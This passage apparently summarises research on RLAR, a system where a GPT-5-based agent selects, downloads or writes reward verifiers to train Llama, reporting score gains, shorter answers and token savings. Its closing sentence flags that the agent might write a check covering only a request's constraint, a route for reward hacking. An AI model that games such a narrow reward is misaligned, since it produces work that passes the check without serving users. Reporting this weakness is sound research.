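Feng and colleagues' own system, RLAR, automates the choice of reward. For each prompt, an agent based on GPT-5 picks a scoring tool from a library. If none fits, it downloads a suitable reward model or writes a new verifier. Llama's average score across all tasks rose from 37.8 to 41.7 and its answers became only 7% shorter, though its conversation rating fell by two points. The system used about 80% fewer paid tokens than having GPT-5 judge every response. The training tasks did not include requests with added constraints, for which the agent might well write a program that checks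 only the constraint.
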